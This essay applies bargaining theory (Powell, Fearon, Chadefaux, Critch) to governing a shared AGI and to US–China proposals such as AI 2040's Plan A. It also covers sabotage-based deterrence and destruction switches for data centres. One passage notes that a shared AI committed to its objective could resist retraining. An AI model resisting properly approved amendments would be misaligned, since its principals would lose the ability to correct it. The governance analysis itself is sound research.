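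However, a shared AI could cause trouble long before it had lasted a million years. If it kept its original goal for 60 years, almost everyone who negotiated that goal would be dead or retired. The founders also would not have to make the goal permanent on the first day. They might first make it stable for a few decades and then extend that period as their technology improved, so opponents might never find an obvious moment to object.

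### Permanent terms or an expiry date

Governments that negotiate before AGI arrives will know little about the world their agreement has to govern. *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, O'Keefe's 2019 report on what contract law can offer such agreements, divides this ignorance into three kinds. People may know the possible outcomes but not which will occur, as with a coin toss. They may not know the possible outcomes, as when they roll an unseen die with an unknown number of sides. Or they may know what will happen but not what it will be like, as when someone is certain to be sent to Uzbekistan but has no idea what living there is like. If the terms are permanent, governments cannot correct any mistakes that result from this ignorance.

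An expiry date lets later governments correct mistakes, but it can also prompt a rush just before or after the date. The US Constitution, drafted in 1787, barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808 and protected that clause from amendment. In the last few years before the deadline, South Carolina reopened its ports to the trade and imported about 40,000 people. Congress banned the trade from 1 January 1808, the first day it could. The naval treaties that had restrained battleship building since 1922 expired on 31 December 1936, and Britain began building two battleships the next day.

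Suppose states A and B each hold half of a prize, which will be divided again in ten years. As in Fearon's model with equal costs of war, the Nash solution will then give each side a share equal to its chance of winning a war. Each can spend 0.05 of the prize on arms that raise its chance by 0.1. If only A arms, A ends up with 0.55 after paying for the weapons and B with 0.4. If both arm, each ends up with 0.45. Each side does better by arming, whatever the other does, so both arm, although each would have kept 0.5 if neither had.

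Forethought warns that such a race could make the original deal break down before it expires. The threat of future retaliation, which deters states from cheating in a repeated game, also weakens as the deal nears its end. And if one side has become much stronger by then, the new terms will reflect its strength, so the weaker side loses the protection it gained by signing early.

States often choose temporary agreements. Using a random sample of international agreements, Koremenos found in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* that states do this more often when they face more uncertainty and are more averse to risk. An end date insures them against a deal that turns out badly. Intelsat's interim agreements worked this way, but in that case both sides expected the stronger party's lead to shrink.

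Fixing the shares permanently is also risky. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) suggest giving each country in a joint AGI project a fixed share of the votes, because if votes followed population, a country could gain power by rapidly creating new citizens, perhaps including digital ones. But they acknowledge that fixed shares could eventually become very disproportionate, as happened in Lebanon, so they want the whole arrangement to be temporary.

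### Staged deals and ways out

States could spread the risk by negotiating in stages. Forethought suggests that two great powers might first divide only the resources they expect to use within about 20 years and promise to negotiate over the rest later. Less would then depend on each round, though a country that grew stronger during the first stage would still do better in the second.

For a shared AI, the stages could depend on what the AI is allowed to do instead of on dates. The principals might first agree on its goals as a research assistant, then require a new agreement before giving it control of weapons or letting it design its successor. They would have no fixed deadline to race towards, but a principal that was gaining strength would have reason to delay the next stage.

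O'Keefe recommends that parties agree in advance to be bound by certain decisions that they or someone else will make later, with better information. The simplest tool is an option. A landowner might accept $100 to keep an offer to sell open for 30 days, which gives the buyer time to learn more. A government might join a shared AI project with an option to leave during the first five years and take a copy of the model with it.

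Another tool is a broad standard, such as a promise to use "best efforts". One American court enforced a promise to market books with "due professional skill and competence", because the publishing industry had recognised practices to compare it with. Another court refused to enforce a promise by an author and a publisher to use their best efforts to agree on a renewal, because the court had nothing to measure those efforts against. An instruction to treat two nations fairly looks more like the second promise, so the principals would need to attach many worked examples before an AI, or anyone else, could apply it predictably.

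Agreements can also include rules for voiding them. Contract law releases a builder from repairing a grain elevator that has burned down, but it does not release a shipper whose voyage grows from 10,000 to 13,000 miles because the Suez Canal closes. Treaty law has a similar rule for fundamental changes that nobody foresaw, but no state has ever invoked it successfully in court. Governments that want to be able to leave a treaty therefore have to write exit terms into it.

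Forethought proposes that the parties could let a future AI model void a deal if it judges that they misunderstood the terms, given what they could have known when they signed. That test would be hard to apply fairly, because a party that took a risk and lost can easily persuade itself that it never understood the risk.

A duty to renegotiate does not guarantee a new deal because, as some tribunals have put it, "an obligation to negotiate is not an obligation to agree." The agreement therefore has to specify what happens if the talks fail, and this default becomes the new disagreement point. Suppose A and B share an AI that produces benefits worth 1 a year, divided equally. Without it, A could produce 0.5 and B only 0.1. If the AI stops when talks fail, the Nash solution gives A 0.7 and B 0.3. If it continues under the old terms, neither side has to accept less than 0.5. B should insist that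 the AI continue, even though this would also preserve any mistake that happened to benefit one of them.

### Weights that move without renegotiation

An agreement can also contain a formula that changes the weights automatically. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that principals with different beliefs about the world would want such a formula. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another. According to a theorem of Harsanyi's, when all the principals hold the same beliefs, an AI can achieve Pareto optimality by maximising a weighted sum of their satisfaction with fixed weights. When their beliefs differ, fixed weights can leave all the principals worse off than they need to be, because the principals miss the chance to bet on their differing beliefs.

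In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0, and neither cares about its colour. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. An equal split is worth 20 to each. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. No robot with fixed weights can follow this policy.

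In general, the AI multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal gave to what the AI then observed. Suppose A and B start with weights of 0.5, and an event occurs to which A had given a probability of 0.9 and B only 0.1. The products are 0.45 and 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling to add up to 1. If a second event occurs to which they had given the same probabilities, A's weight rises to about 0.99, and B has lost nearly all its influence even though the agreement has not changed.

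B agreed to this because it expected to win its bets, and it will see the deal differently after losing them. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) suggests that making the implicit bets explicit could help negotiations succeed, provided the principals still uphold the contract after the bets are settled. If they can leave, the loser will want to, which is an ordinary commitment problem. If they cannot, the deal holds, but B's citizens may lose their say for generations because their government made two bad forecasts.

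Being right about the facts doesn't give anyone a better claim to have their wishes served. Critch concedes that the result is a little counterintuitive but notes that Pareto optimality requires it. The principals could still set a minimum weight and accept a less efficient deal. In the cake example, a minimum of 0.4 for each person would restore the equal split and lower each person's expected satisfaction by 7. An AI's objective is important enough that this protection is probably worth the loss.

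The formula can't replace renegotiation. It takes the starting weights as given, and even a policy that serves only one principal would be Pareto optimal. It assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs, although each might gain by misreporting them. The weights don't change when an event surprises both principals equally, or when what either principal wants changes.

### When nobody can leave

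Britain left the European Union in 2020 with its own government, courts and army still working. A government that had relied on a shared AI for its administration and defence might have nothing comparable to fall back on. If it could take a copy of the AI, it could manage alone, but the other principals would then face a rival with an AI as capable as their own. They would have good reason to refuse to allow a copy, and without one the right to leave might be of little use.

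Weaker members of ordinary organisations can protect themselves by threatening to leave, and when a member does leave, everyone can compare two ways of doing things. Both benefits disappear if there is only one AI and nobody can leave it. Ebenezer Dukakis, commenting on MacAskill and Hadshar's note, would rather design global governance to survive as many simultaneous failures as possible than let everything depend on a single system.

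Outsiders would lose even more. Under treaty law, an agreement between two states places no obligations on a third without its consent. But the kind of lock-in that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe would probably require control over everyone. The institution would have to stop outsiders from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution or settling in space beyond its reach. A bargain between two governments would therefore either govern people who never agreed to it or remain vulnerable to them.

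MacAskill and Hadshar address this problem because they think the first AGI project might become a world government. They would reserve control for a coalition of democracies and, as in the draft AGI treaty, offer outsiders benefits and assurances. They argue that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing hundreds of millions of people adds far more moral diversity than extending that coalition to all 8 billion. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

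These are reasonable grounds for choosing the first members, but weaker grounds for making the choice permanent, since countries change and the people left out have not agreed to it. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that most of the people whose interests are at stake have not been born, so even a vote of everyone alive would leave them out. The negotiators cannot consult future people, but they can leave them the power to change the agreement.

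### Agreeing on the rule for revision

Some permanence may still be worth having. A society might want to guarantee basic rights indefinitely, or to prevent anyone from ever locking in something worse. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a good institution might resist all changes except those made through a few approved channels, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The technology that could make a goal permanent could then be used to protect those channels.

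The parties should agree at the start on a rule for revision, a lesson from interstate bargaining that still applies here. States can get by with a bad rule because they have many unofficial ways around it, but the principals of a permanent AI would have only the rule they wrote. A right to demand a review after a fixed period, with the old terms staying in force meanwhile, seems safer than an expiry date. It gives the parties less reason to race for advantage, and no party to the Antarctic Treaty has needed to use that treaty's own right of review. If the weights depend on population or wealth, an independent body should measure these again on a fixed schedule, because any party that expects to lose from a new count will try to prevent it.

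The hardest choice is how many principals must consent to a change. If one can block every change, the others may wait years, as the IMF's members did. But a powerful government may refuse to join without a veto. A compromise would limit each veto to a short list of vital interests and let a large majority decide the rest.

The amendment rule also has to work on the AI, which has a reason to resist retraining if it is strongly committed to its present objective. That objective would therefore have to include accepting properly approved amendments. The principals could test whether the AI accepts them by amending something minor in the first year. They should also settle the rule before any of them knows who will be ahead at the first review, because a principal that knows it will be ahead has little reason to agree to a fair rule.

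## When capability gains shift power faster than parties can renegotiate

A rule for revising an agreement helps only if the agreement lasts until the next review. If one party is gaining strength quickly enough, the other may do better to break the deal now than to wait. This can happen even when neither party is bluffing or hiding anything, and fast AI progress makes it more likely.

### A deal that fails with nothing hidden

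Private information explains many failed negotiations, but Powell points out that it explains some wars badly. In the late 1930s, Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Germany while they were unsure how much Hitler wanted. The British government became more willing to fight as it grew surer of his aims. If uncertainty had been the whole problem, learning his aims should have helped Britain and France reach a settlement with Germany.

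Powell models two states that know everything about each other. They divide a benefit that arrives every year, and neither can commit to a future division. Either can fight at any time, which destroys part of the benefit but permanently settles who gets the rest.

Suppose a prize yields 1 a year forever and the discount factor is 0.9, so the prize is worth 10 in total. Fighting destroys a tenth of that value. States A and B are evenly matched now, so A can expect half of 9, or 4.5, from fighting. Next year B's chance of winning will rise to 0.9 and stay there.

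B wants A to wait, but the most it can give A this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year, A could get only 0.9 by fighting. If B then makes all the offers, it has no reason to give A more than that, which is worth 0.81 today after discounting. Waiting therefore brings A at most 1.81, and A fights because fighting now would bring it more. B would promise A half the prize every year to prevent this, but both know B would stop sharing the prize once it was strong.

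The deal holds only if B's chance rises no higher than about 0.57. That limit depends partly on who makes the offers. Powell lets the declining side make them, which makes waiting worth 2.71 to A and raises the limit to about 0.68. A still fights if B's chance jumps to 0.9.

Patience helps states keep promises in a repeated game, but here it makes matters worse. With a discount factor of 0.99 and B making the offers, the limit falls to about 0.51, because one year's prize can't make up for a weaker position in every later year.

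The same shift can pass peacefully if it takes longer. If B's chance of winning rose from 0.5 to 0.9 over ten years, by 0.04 a year, B could keep A from fighting by giving it about 0.77 of the prize in the first year, 0.45 in the tenth and 0.09 a year after that. A ends up just as weak, but B gives it larger shares while the shift is under way.

Negotiating more often would not fix the one-year version. Even if the two states met every month, B could hand over no more than a year's prize before its chance reached 0.9. A still couldn't trust promises about later years, because frequent reviews can update outdated shares but can't make a much stronger party keep its word.

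### What takes the place of fighting

In this theory, fighting represents any wasteful step that secures an expected share, and Powell applies the same reasoning to coups and civil wars. If one principal of a shared AI expected to fall behind, it could sabotage its rival's data centres, seize the shared system, or leave and build an AI alone while it still had enough chips and researchers.

Some of these steps could destroy much less value than war. If breaking away destroyed a hundredth of the value instead of a tenth, the limit in Powell's version would fall from 0.68 to about 0.57. Copying a model's parameters might destroy almost nothing, so the principals would have less to lose by splitting up. Seizure would be easiest for whichever principal hosted the hardware, so a government that joins a project on someone else's territory should ask what it would have left if the host took over.

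Sabotage is less final than the war in the model, because the victim can rebuild and the declining side may face the same choice again a year or two later. Each round would also give the victim a reason to hide its next data centre better.

Staying ready to fight is expensive too. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powell treats the cost of deterrence as a separate cause of war. In the example, an equal split is worth 5 to each side and a war at even odds is worth 4.5. If each side has to spend more than 0.05 a year on defences that the winner of a war could do without, war becomes the better choice. Rivals in AI would likewise have to spend money on spare chips, security and spying for as long as they distrusted each other.

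### When the share itself brings power

The jump in B's strength comes from outside the bargain, but states also bargain over things that make their owners stronger, such as land with factories on it. A state that gives up such land will be weaker in the next negotiation and may have to give up more. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, found that the state would usually still concede rather than fight at once, provided that small concessions change the odds of winning only slightly.

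Suppose each state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, and a war would cause A a one-time loss of 1. If land had no effect on strength, B could demand an extra tenth of the land immediately and A would give in. Because land does affect strength, A resists harder, and B can demand only a hundredth each year. A never fights, since no single hundredth is worth a war. Starting from an equal division, A loses all its land in about 50 years.

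A weight in a shared AI's objective would work much like this land. It affects whose research, factories and defences get the AI's help, and that help makes a principal stronger at the next review. A principal could lose its influence peacefully, through a series of amendments, none of them bad enough to justify leaving. A minimum weight could prevent this only if the stronger principal couldn't bargain it away too.

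How much a state can gain through repeated small concessions depends on how strongly resources affect the odds of winning a war. In Fearon's model, if extra resources change the odds only a little, the two sides settle near an equal division from almost any starting point. If they change the odds a lot, the larger state gradually absorbs the smaller one. AI may resemble the second, more dangerous case, because a party can use its computing power to develop better AI, earn more money and buy more computing power. It is uncertain how strong this feedback loop is.

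Sudden changes in power can still cause war. Land beyond a river or a mountain ridge may bring a large military advantage, so a state might fight before giving up any of it. In Fearon's model, a jump in power of any size can cause war if the states are patient enough. Powell shows that this happens because the model treats the damage from war as a one-time loss, which becomes trivial beside a long future. If war instead destroys a tenth of everything, a state's chance of winning has to jump by at least 0.11. An ordinary new AI model would probably not shift power that much, but one that could do all the work of AI researchers might.

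### Bargaining over speed

If both sides can see a dangerous shift in power coming, the rising side could offer to rise more slowly. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) adds this option to the usual model by letting states negotiate over the resources that determine their strength as well as over territory. War never occurs in this model, however large the expected shift, because the rising side can give up enough strength now to make its promises believable.

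In the example, B could limit its chance of winning to 0.56 and give A the whole prize in the first year. Waiting would then be worth 4.56 to A, slightly more than fighting. It would be worth 5.44 to B, compared with 4.5 from a war, so limiting itself is in B's own interest.

In 1922 the United States had a fast-growing navy and an economy that could support a larger one than Britain's. It still helped stop the naval race by scrapping ships under the Washington Naval Treaty, including many under construction. In 1951 France and West Germany put their coal and steel industries under a common authority with four other countries. Chadefaux notes that this let Germany grow without allowing it to rearm unnoticed.

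The partition of Poland in 1772 is a less attractive case. Austria feared that Russia's victories over Turkey would upset the balance of power, and Chadefaux describes how Austria received Polish territory as compensation. The great powers avoided a war with each other by taking territory from Poland. Two governments that wanted to balance their shares of an AI could also compensate each other with something that belongs to a third.

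Chadefaux also explains that bargaining over speed may fail when a capability, such as knowledge or experience, is almost impossible to give up. An AI developer can hand over chips, but its researchers can't unlearn a better training method. They could, however, publish the method, which would remove the advantage it gives them.

Strength and prosperity can also be hard to separate. China, for example, might refuse to slow its economy just to reassure its neighbours. When the same resources provide both, Chadefaux finds that war becomes possible again if the rising side cares less about the future than the declining side does. AI has this problem in an extreme form, since a model that speeds up medical research can probably speed up weapons research too, and slowing it down would delay both.

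Restraint is harder for a party that has other rivals or domestic opponents. A country that weakens itself to reassure one neighbour also becomes weaker against the rest, and an AI company that slows down for one competitor may fall behind others. Leaders who agree to restraint can also put themselves in danger. In 1930 a gunman shot the Japanese prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, whose government had signed a naval arms limitation treaty that many on the right saw as a betrayal.

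### What task length says about power

The research organisation METR measures AI progress by a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. On coding tasks, time horizons have grown exponentially for years, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Growth may have sped up, but the best models now do so well on METR's tests that it is hard to tell.

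Exponential growth can outpace a schedule like the IMF's five-yearly quota reviews. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would double 15 times between two reviews, growing about 33,000-fold. Such a trend might not last five years, but even one year of it would bring an eightfold increase.

Task length is not the same as bargaining power, however, which depends on how far ahead a party is. Two rivals whose models improve equally fast may keep the same relative position. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critical essay, puts the American lead over China at perhaps eight months. If time horizons in both countries doubled every four months, that lead would mean American models could handle tasks about four times as long as Chinese ones, and the ratio would stay the same as both advanced.

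Faster progress makes a lead of a given length more valuable. If time horizons doubled only once a year, an eight-month lead would let the leader's AI complete tasks about 1.6 times as long as its rival's could. Even a large lead in software doesn't automatically bring power, because a country also needs chips, electricity, factories, armed forces and institutions that put the AI to use. The same essay points out that China leads in batteries, power plants and industrial robots, among other things.

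Nobody can therefore infer a country's odds of winning a conflict from METR's figures. But governments may act on their expectations, even wrong ones. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, cites METR's trend as one reason he expects AI to take over AI research completely by about the end of 2028. A government that believed this and expected its rival to reach that point first would have reason to act beforehand.

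### Insurance before the odds are known

Uncertainty about who will get ahead also gives rivals a reason to share. In Forethought's example, the United States and China would each value a gamble with equal chances of 10,000 units of resources or 1 unit the same as a guaranteed 100, so each would much prefer a guaranteed 5,000.

Forethought measures the gain from a deal as the total, 10,000 units, minus what the two countries would need to be as well off as in a race. If they are equally likely to win the race, each needs 100 units and the gain is 9,800. If one country has a 90% chance of winning, the gain falls to 6,016. At 99%, it falls to 879, and the likely winner would demand at least 91% of the total.

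Waiting therefore reduces the gain even if neither side knows which of them the next piece of news will favor. Suppose two evenly matched countries will learn tomorrow that one of them has a 90% chance of winning. Almost 3,800 units of the gain will then be lost, whichever country it is. Forethought concludes that both should prefer to settle early, although the weaker side may have to offer extra to persuade a stronger side that would otherwise hold out.

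These figures assume logarithmic utility, in which every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same. Changing only that assumption changes the result a great deal:

| How satisfaction rises with resources | Guaranteed amount worth as much as the even gamble | Odds at which both accept an even split |
|---|---|---|
| With the logarithm | 100 | About 0.08 to 0.92 |
| With the square root | About 2,550 | About 0.30 to 0.70 |
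| In direct proportion | About 5,000 | None |

A government that mainly wants to survive and live well probably fits the first row. One that wants its ideology to fill as much of the universe as possible is closer to the last row, and has little reason to insure itself. The two might be hard to tell apart in a negotiation, since a cautious government could get better terms by pretending not to mind the risk.

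Forethought also assumes that both sides agree on the odds, but the argument can still hold if they are somewhat overconfident. If each country thought its own chance of winning was 90%, both would still prefer an even split. The assumption that the winner takes nearly everything matters more. If the loser would keep 1,000 units instead of 1, a gamble at even odds would be worth about 3,200 units, so there would be much less to gain from a deal.

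Even if all the assumptions hold, somebody has to make the winner share. A country that learns its chance of winning has risen to 99% would value a race at about 9,100 units and its half under the deal at 5,000, so it would be better off breaking the deal, as B would in Powell's model. Signing early gives both sides a good bargain at the time, but power can still shift afterwards.

### Deterrence by sabotage

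One way to prevent such a shift is to threaten anyone who attempts it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The declining side's temptation to strike is thus meant to deter the rising side from trying.

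Forethought sees some value in each country keeping a way to disable the other's systems, because a country would then need a much bigger lead before it could gain from breaking an agreement. Both would have to give up some protection, as the superpowers did when they limited their missile defences.

To deter a bid for dominance, rivals have to notice it in time to stop it. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that this is harder than supporters of such deterrence acknowledge. Radar can detect a nuclear missile launch, and each side knows that the other has radar. In a discussion below *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, its writer compares AI deterrence to asking a panel of quarrelling experts whether the missiles are already in the air.

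False alarms could be common even with fairly good intelligence. Suppose a real bid for dominance occurs one year in twenty, and a warning system catches 90% of real bids but also gives a warning in 10% of the years without one. About two thirds of its warnings would then be false. A government that acted on every warning would attack many harmless projects, but if it waited for certainty it might act too late.

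### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) combines mutual threats with an agreement about the pace of AI development. It is a detailed scenario that recommends a course of action rather than predicting one. In it, the American and Chinese governments jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would spread changes that might otherwise take a single year over about a decade.

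Rodriguez and Cox summarise the four principles of a proposed deal between countries. Governments would forbid the explosive progress that could result from AI doing AI research, and developers would publish how they train their models. Several companies in several countries would be allowed to catch up with the leader. Finally, if the deal collapsed, the countries would destroy the computing power they had added since signing it.

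*Introducing Plan A* (Scott Alexander, 2026) describes an agreement in which the American and Chinese governments would set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it for both countries at the same time. They would also limit economic growth that relies on AI. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would increase about ninefold in ten years. An agreement that limited only weapons would not address this shift.

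*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, describes an arrangement for destroying computing power in which the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither country could defend its data centres for long, but each could wreck its own before leaving. Both would keep a smaller reserve of chips, in proportion to the balance of power before the deal. Alternatively, each country could have a switch that shuts down the other's new data centres.

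This is a clever answer to Powell's problem. A country that broke the agreement couldn't use the chips it had gained under it to win a conflict, so its chance of winning would stay closer to what it was at the start. A breakdown would also destroy a lot of wealth, giving both sides more reason to avoid one. Neither country can give up what it has learned, but publishing research would address this by giving both the same knowledge.

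Destroying chips offers incomplete protection because it would leave behind the robots, factories and scientific discoveries that AI had produced by then. It may also favour one side. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that if China's economy depended less on advanced chips, China could gain by triggering the destruction. The country that would suffer less would have a threat advantage, which it could use to demand better terms on everything else.

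The essay's main objection is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements. In one scene set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AIs to keep learning while they work. American regulators consider it dangerous, but Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents bargain, make threats and yell at each other until China agrees to a ban in both countries. Governments would hardly accept such exposure to a rival without knowing how to resolve disputes short of mutual destruction.

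One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to add and would welcome a better system. He or she also argued that openness and mutual threats would improve on the present situation even if governments had to handle each dispute as it came up. Handling disputes this way may be enough for occasional arguments about a dangerous training method, but the principals of a shared AI would disagree about its goals far more often and couldn't take every dispute to their presidents.

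China may also have no interest in the deal. According to the essay, a rising power probably wouldn't accept such an intrusive agreement to avoid a defeat it doesn't expect. The scenario's author replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. Both points may be right, in which case the best time to negotiate is while each government still seriously doubts it will win.

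Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that good monitoring cannot create a bargaining range when one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable. Washington might refuse the concessions China would need, and Beijing would see an agreement that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Chinese leaders could understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI that they controlled.

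The team behind Plan A gives it, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports a co-author's estimate that such a slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years, or about 7% a year if the risk is constant.

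A longer delay is therefore not always safer. Alexander points to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. The countries would need to use the time well before their own agreement was suspended or expired. Plan A also relies on inspectors being able to find nearly all the world's AI chips.

Plan A mostly postpones the question of an AI's goals. Alexander expects each country to give its AIs its own values or leave the choice to companies and individuals, after which the AIs would bargain with each other. A shared AI would require a further agreement, which rivals would be better able to reach if they had already limited how fast they could overtake each other.

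### When one company slows down

A leading AI developer could also slow down without any agreement. Suppose it delays training its next model by six weeks to improve security, and its closest competitor is three weeks behind. The competitor then reaches the same capabilities first, and the world gets them only three weeks later than it would have without the delay.

Such a delay might be worthwhile for the developer's own security, but it has little in common with bargaining over speed. No rival has promised anything in return, and the developer has accepted no limit that others can enforce. Under Chadefaux's argument, a rising state gains from restraint because restraint prevents an attack, whereas a company that slows down alone may just let its competitors catch up.

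A state can sometimes reduce the danger of war by restraining itself alone. In 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops, including withdrawals from Eastern Europe. Chadefaux credits the announcement with making a surprise attack almost impossible. The Soviet Union could do this alone because it was the country the West feared would attack. The danger of a race between several AI developers doesn't depend on any one of them, so one developer couldn't remove it alone.

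A government could slow all the developers in its country at once. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He believes Chinese progress builds largely on American progress, so slowing American companies should also slow Chinese ones. Regulating first would be a much stronger opening offer than a delay at one company, but it would be risky for the United States if China were less dependent than he believes.

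### Agree early and limit the rate of change

The lesson from interstate bargaining that still applies here is to make a deal early and limit how fast power can shift afterwards. Without the limit, whichever party eventually takes the lead is free to break the deal. If the parties set the limit late, it may do little more than preserve one side's lead, which the other side has no reason to accept.

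The founding agreement for a shared AI could cap how much computing power each principal may add outside the project each year, and the principals could raise the cap only by joint agreement. They could also share any research that improved the AI's abilities, because a principal can't give up knowledge once it has it. Tying each principal's weight in the AI's objective to its current strength would be a mistake, because a principal that pulled ahead could then use the AI to pull further ahead. But fixed weights would give that principal a growing reason to leave, so the agreement would need the cap as well.

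The cap would be hard to set. In the worked example, A keeps the deal if B's chance of winning rises by no more than about seven percentage points in the first year. Real governments can't measure their odds that precisely, and would have to count chips or data centres instead. They should set the cap well below their best estimate of the safe level, because a principal that sees itself falling behind may act before anyone can correct a mistake.

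## When the agreement shapes what people value

A cap on computing power can keep one principal from overtaking another, but what the AI does still affects both. In Fearon's basic model, a state that gets 0.6 of a territory doesn't care how its neighbour uses the other 0.4. When people divide influence over an AI's values, they often do care how others use their share. They may also refuse to give up a principle whatever they are offered, and years of advice from an AI may change what they want.

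### Caring about the other side's share

Suppose A and B divide everything a shared AI produces. Having all of it would be worth 1 to either side, but each dislikes the other's way of life and would lose 0.9 if the other had all of it to spend that way. Smaller shares bring proportionally smaller gains and losses. With an even split, each side gains 0.5 and loses 0.45, leaving it only 0.05 better off than if the AI had produced nothing. That leaves almost no room to bargain. If A got 53% and B got 47%, B would be better off if neither side got anything.

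If the loss exceeds 1, no split satisfies both sides. With a loss of 1.2, an even split leaves each side at −0.1, and increasing one side's share reduces the other's by the same amount.

If the two sides fail to agree, however, they may end up in a contest, and the loser would have to watch the winner spend everything. At even odds, with each side also losing 0.1 by fighting, a contest would leave each at −0.2. Both would still prefer the split, but their dislike of each other's plans narrows the bargaining range. In the earlier territorial dispute, both sides preferred any share between 0.5 and 0.7 for A to war. If each also lost 0.9 for every unit the other held, the range would shrink to between about 0.55 and 0.65, because each unit would matter nearly twice as much to both sides while the losses from fighting stayed the same.

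When the loss is 1.2, both governments do best if neither gets any of the AI's output. So rivals who detest each other's plans may find it easier to agree on what not to build than on how to share the results.

### Drawing lots for a principle

Some disagreements about an AI's goals have no obvious middle ground. If one government thinks a shared AI must never create digital minds that can suffer, allowing only a few is hardly a compromise.

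Powell argues that even an indivisible prize leaves room for a deal, because war is a lottery that destroys part of the prize. Suppose the prize is worth 1, state A would win a war against state B with probability 0.6, and fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize's value. War is then worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B, while drawing lots at the same odds would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. But whoever loses the draw can still go to war, which is why Powell calls this a commitment problem. He compares it to a contract dispute in which both companies would rather pay for arbitration than for a trial. Arbitration does little for them if the loser can go to court anyway.

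A shared AI might solve this problem by carrying out the result of the draw. If the losing government could neither retrain nor sabotage the AI, it could not go back on its word. Lotteries might then be more practical for an AI's goals than they have been for land.

Powell's calculation counts only what each side ends up with, but governments may also care how they got there. A government that loses a war over a principle can tell its people that it resisted, while one that loses a random draw has to admit that it agreed to the risk. A government may therefore see signing such an agreement as a betrayal. If this adds a loss of more than 0.12 for A, or more than 0.08 for B, that side will prefer to fight, however reliably the AI would enforce the result. It may see accepting payment to give up its principle the same way.

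The parties can also make an issue harder to divide. Powell cites two political scientists on this point. Stacie Goddard argues that whether a territory seems divisible depends on how the parties justify their claims to it while they bargain, and Ron Hassner finds that disputed land comes to seem less divisible as a dispute drags on. Negotiators over a shared AI would therefore be wise to settle contentious clauses early and describe them modestly, because a leader who has called a training document the defence of a civilisation will find it hard to give up any part of it.

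### When money makes a deal less acceptable

Psychologists call a value sacred if people treat it as a moral commitment that they should not trade for material benefits. In earlier laboratory studies, mostly of North American students, people reacted angrily to such trades but were often willing to compromise. Some researchers concluded that these values were only "pseudosacred". Ginges, Atran and colleagues tested whether this was also true of people with much more at stake in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007).

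Researchers surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Everyone in the experiments opposed the proposed compromises, but some would not accept them however much their people gained in return. The researchers called these participants moral absolutists, and they made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly 80% of the refugees.

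The researchers then described hypothetical peace deals, giving each participant one of three versions at random. In one basic deal for settlers, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank. Some settlers read only that. Others read that the United States would also pay Israel a billion dollars a year for 100 years. The rest read that the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which they hold sacred. Refugees and students read similar sets of deals about their own claims.

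When a deal included money or another material benefit, absolutists became angrier and more supportive of violent opposition, while other participants became less hostile to the deal. A concession by the other side over its own sacred values had the opposite effect on absolutists. It cut the odds of intense support for violence among settlers by three quarters, and the odds that refugees would feel joy at hearing of a suicide attack by almost half. Participants did not think these deals were any more likely to work, so greater optimism does not explain the change.

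Answers about imaginary deals may not predict how people would respond to real ones, and negotiators do not need to satisfy everyone. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* reports a test of 256 possible deals on representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians. Both groups preferred 55 of them to the status quo. The most popular deals included freedom of movement for everyone, open access to holy sites, prisoner releases and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. Both studies can be right, because a deal can appeal to a population on average while a committed minority is ready to fight it. *What Sustains Wars*, a later review, warns that attempts to buy off devoted adversaries could well backfire.

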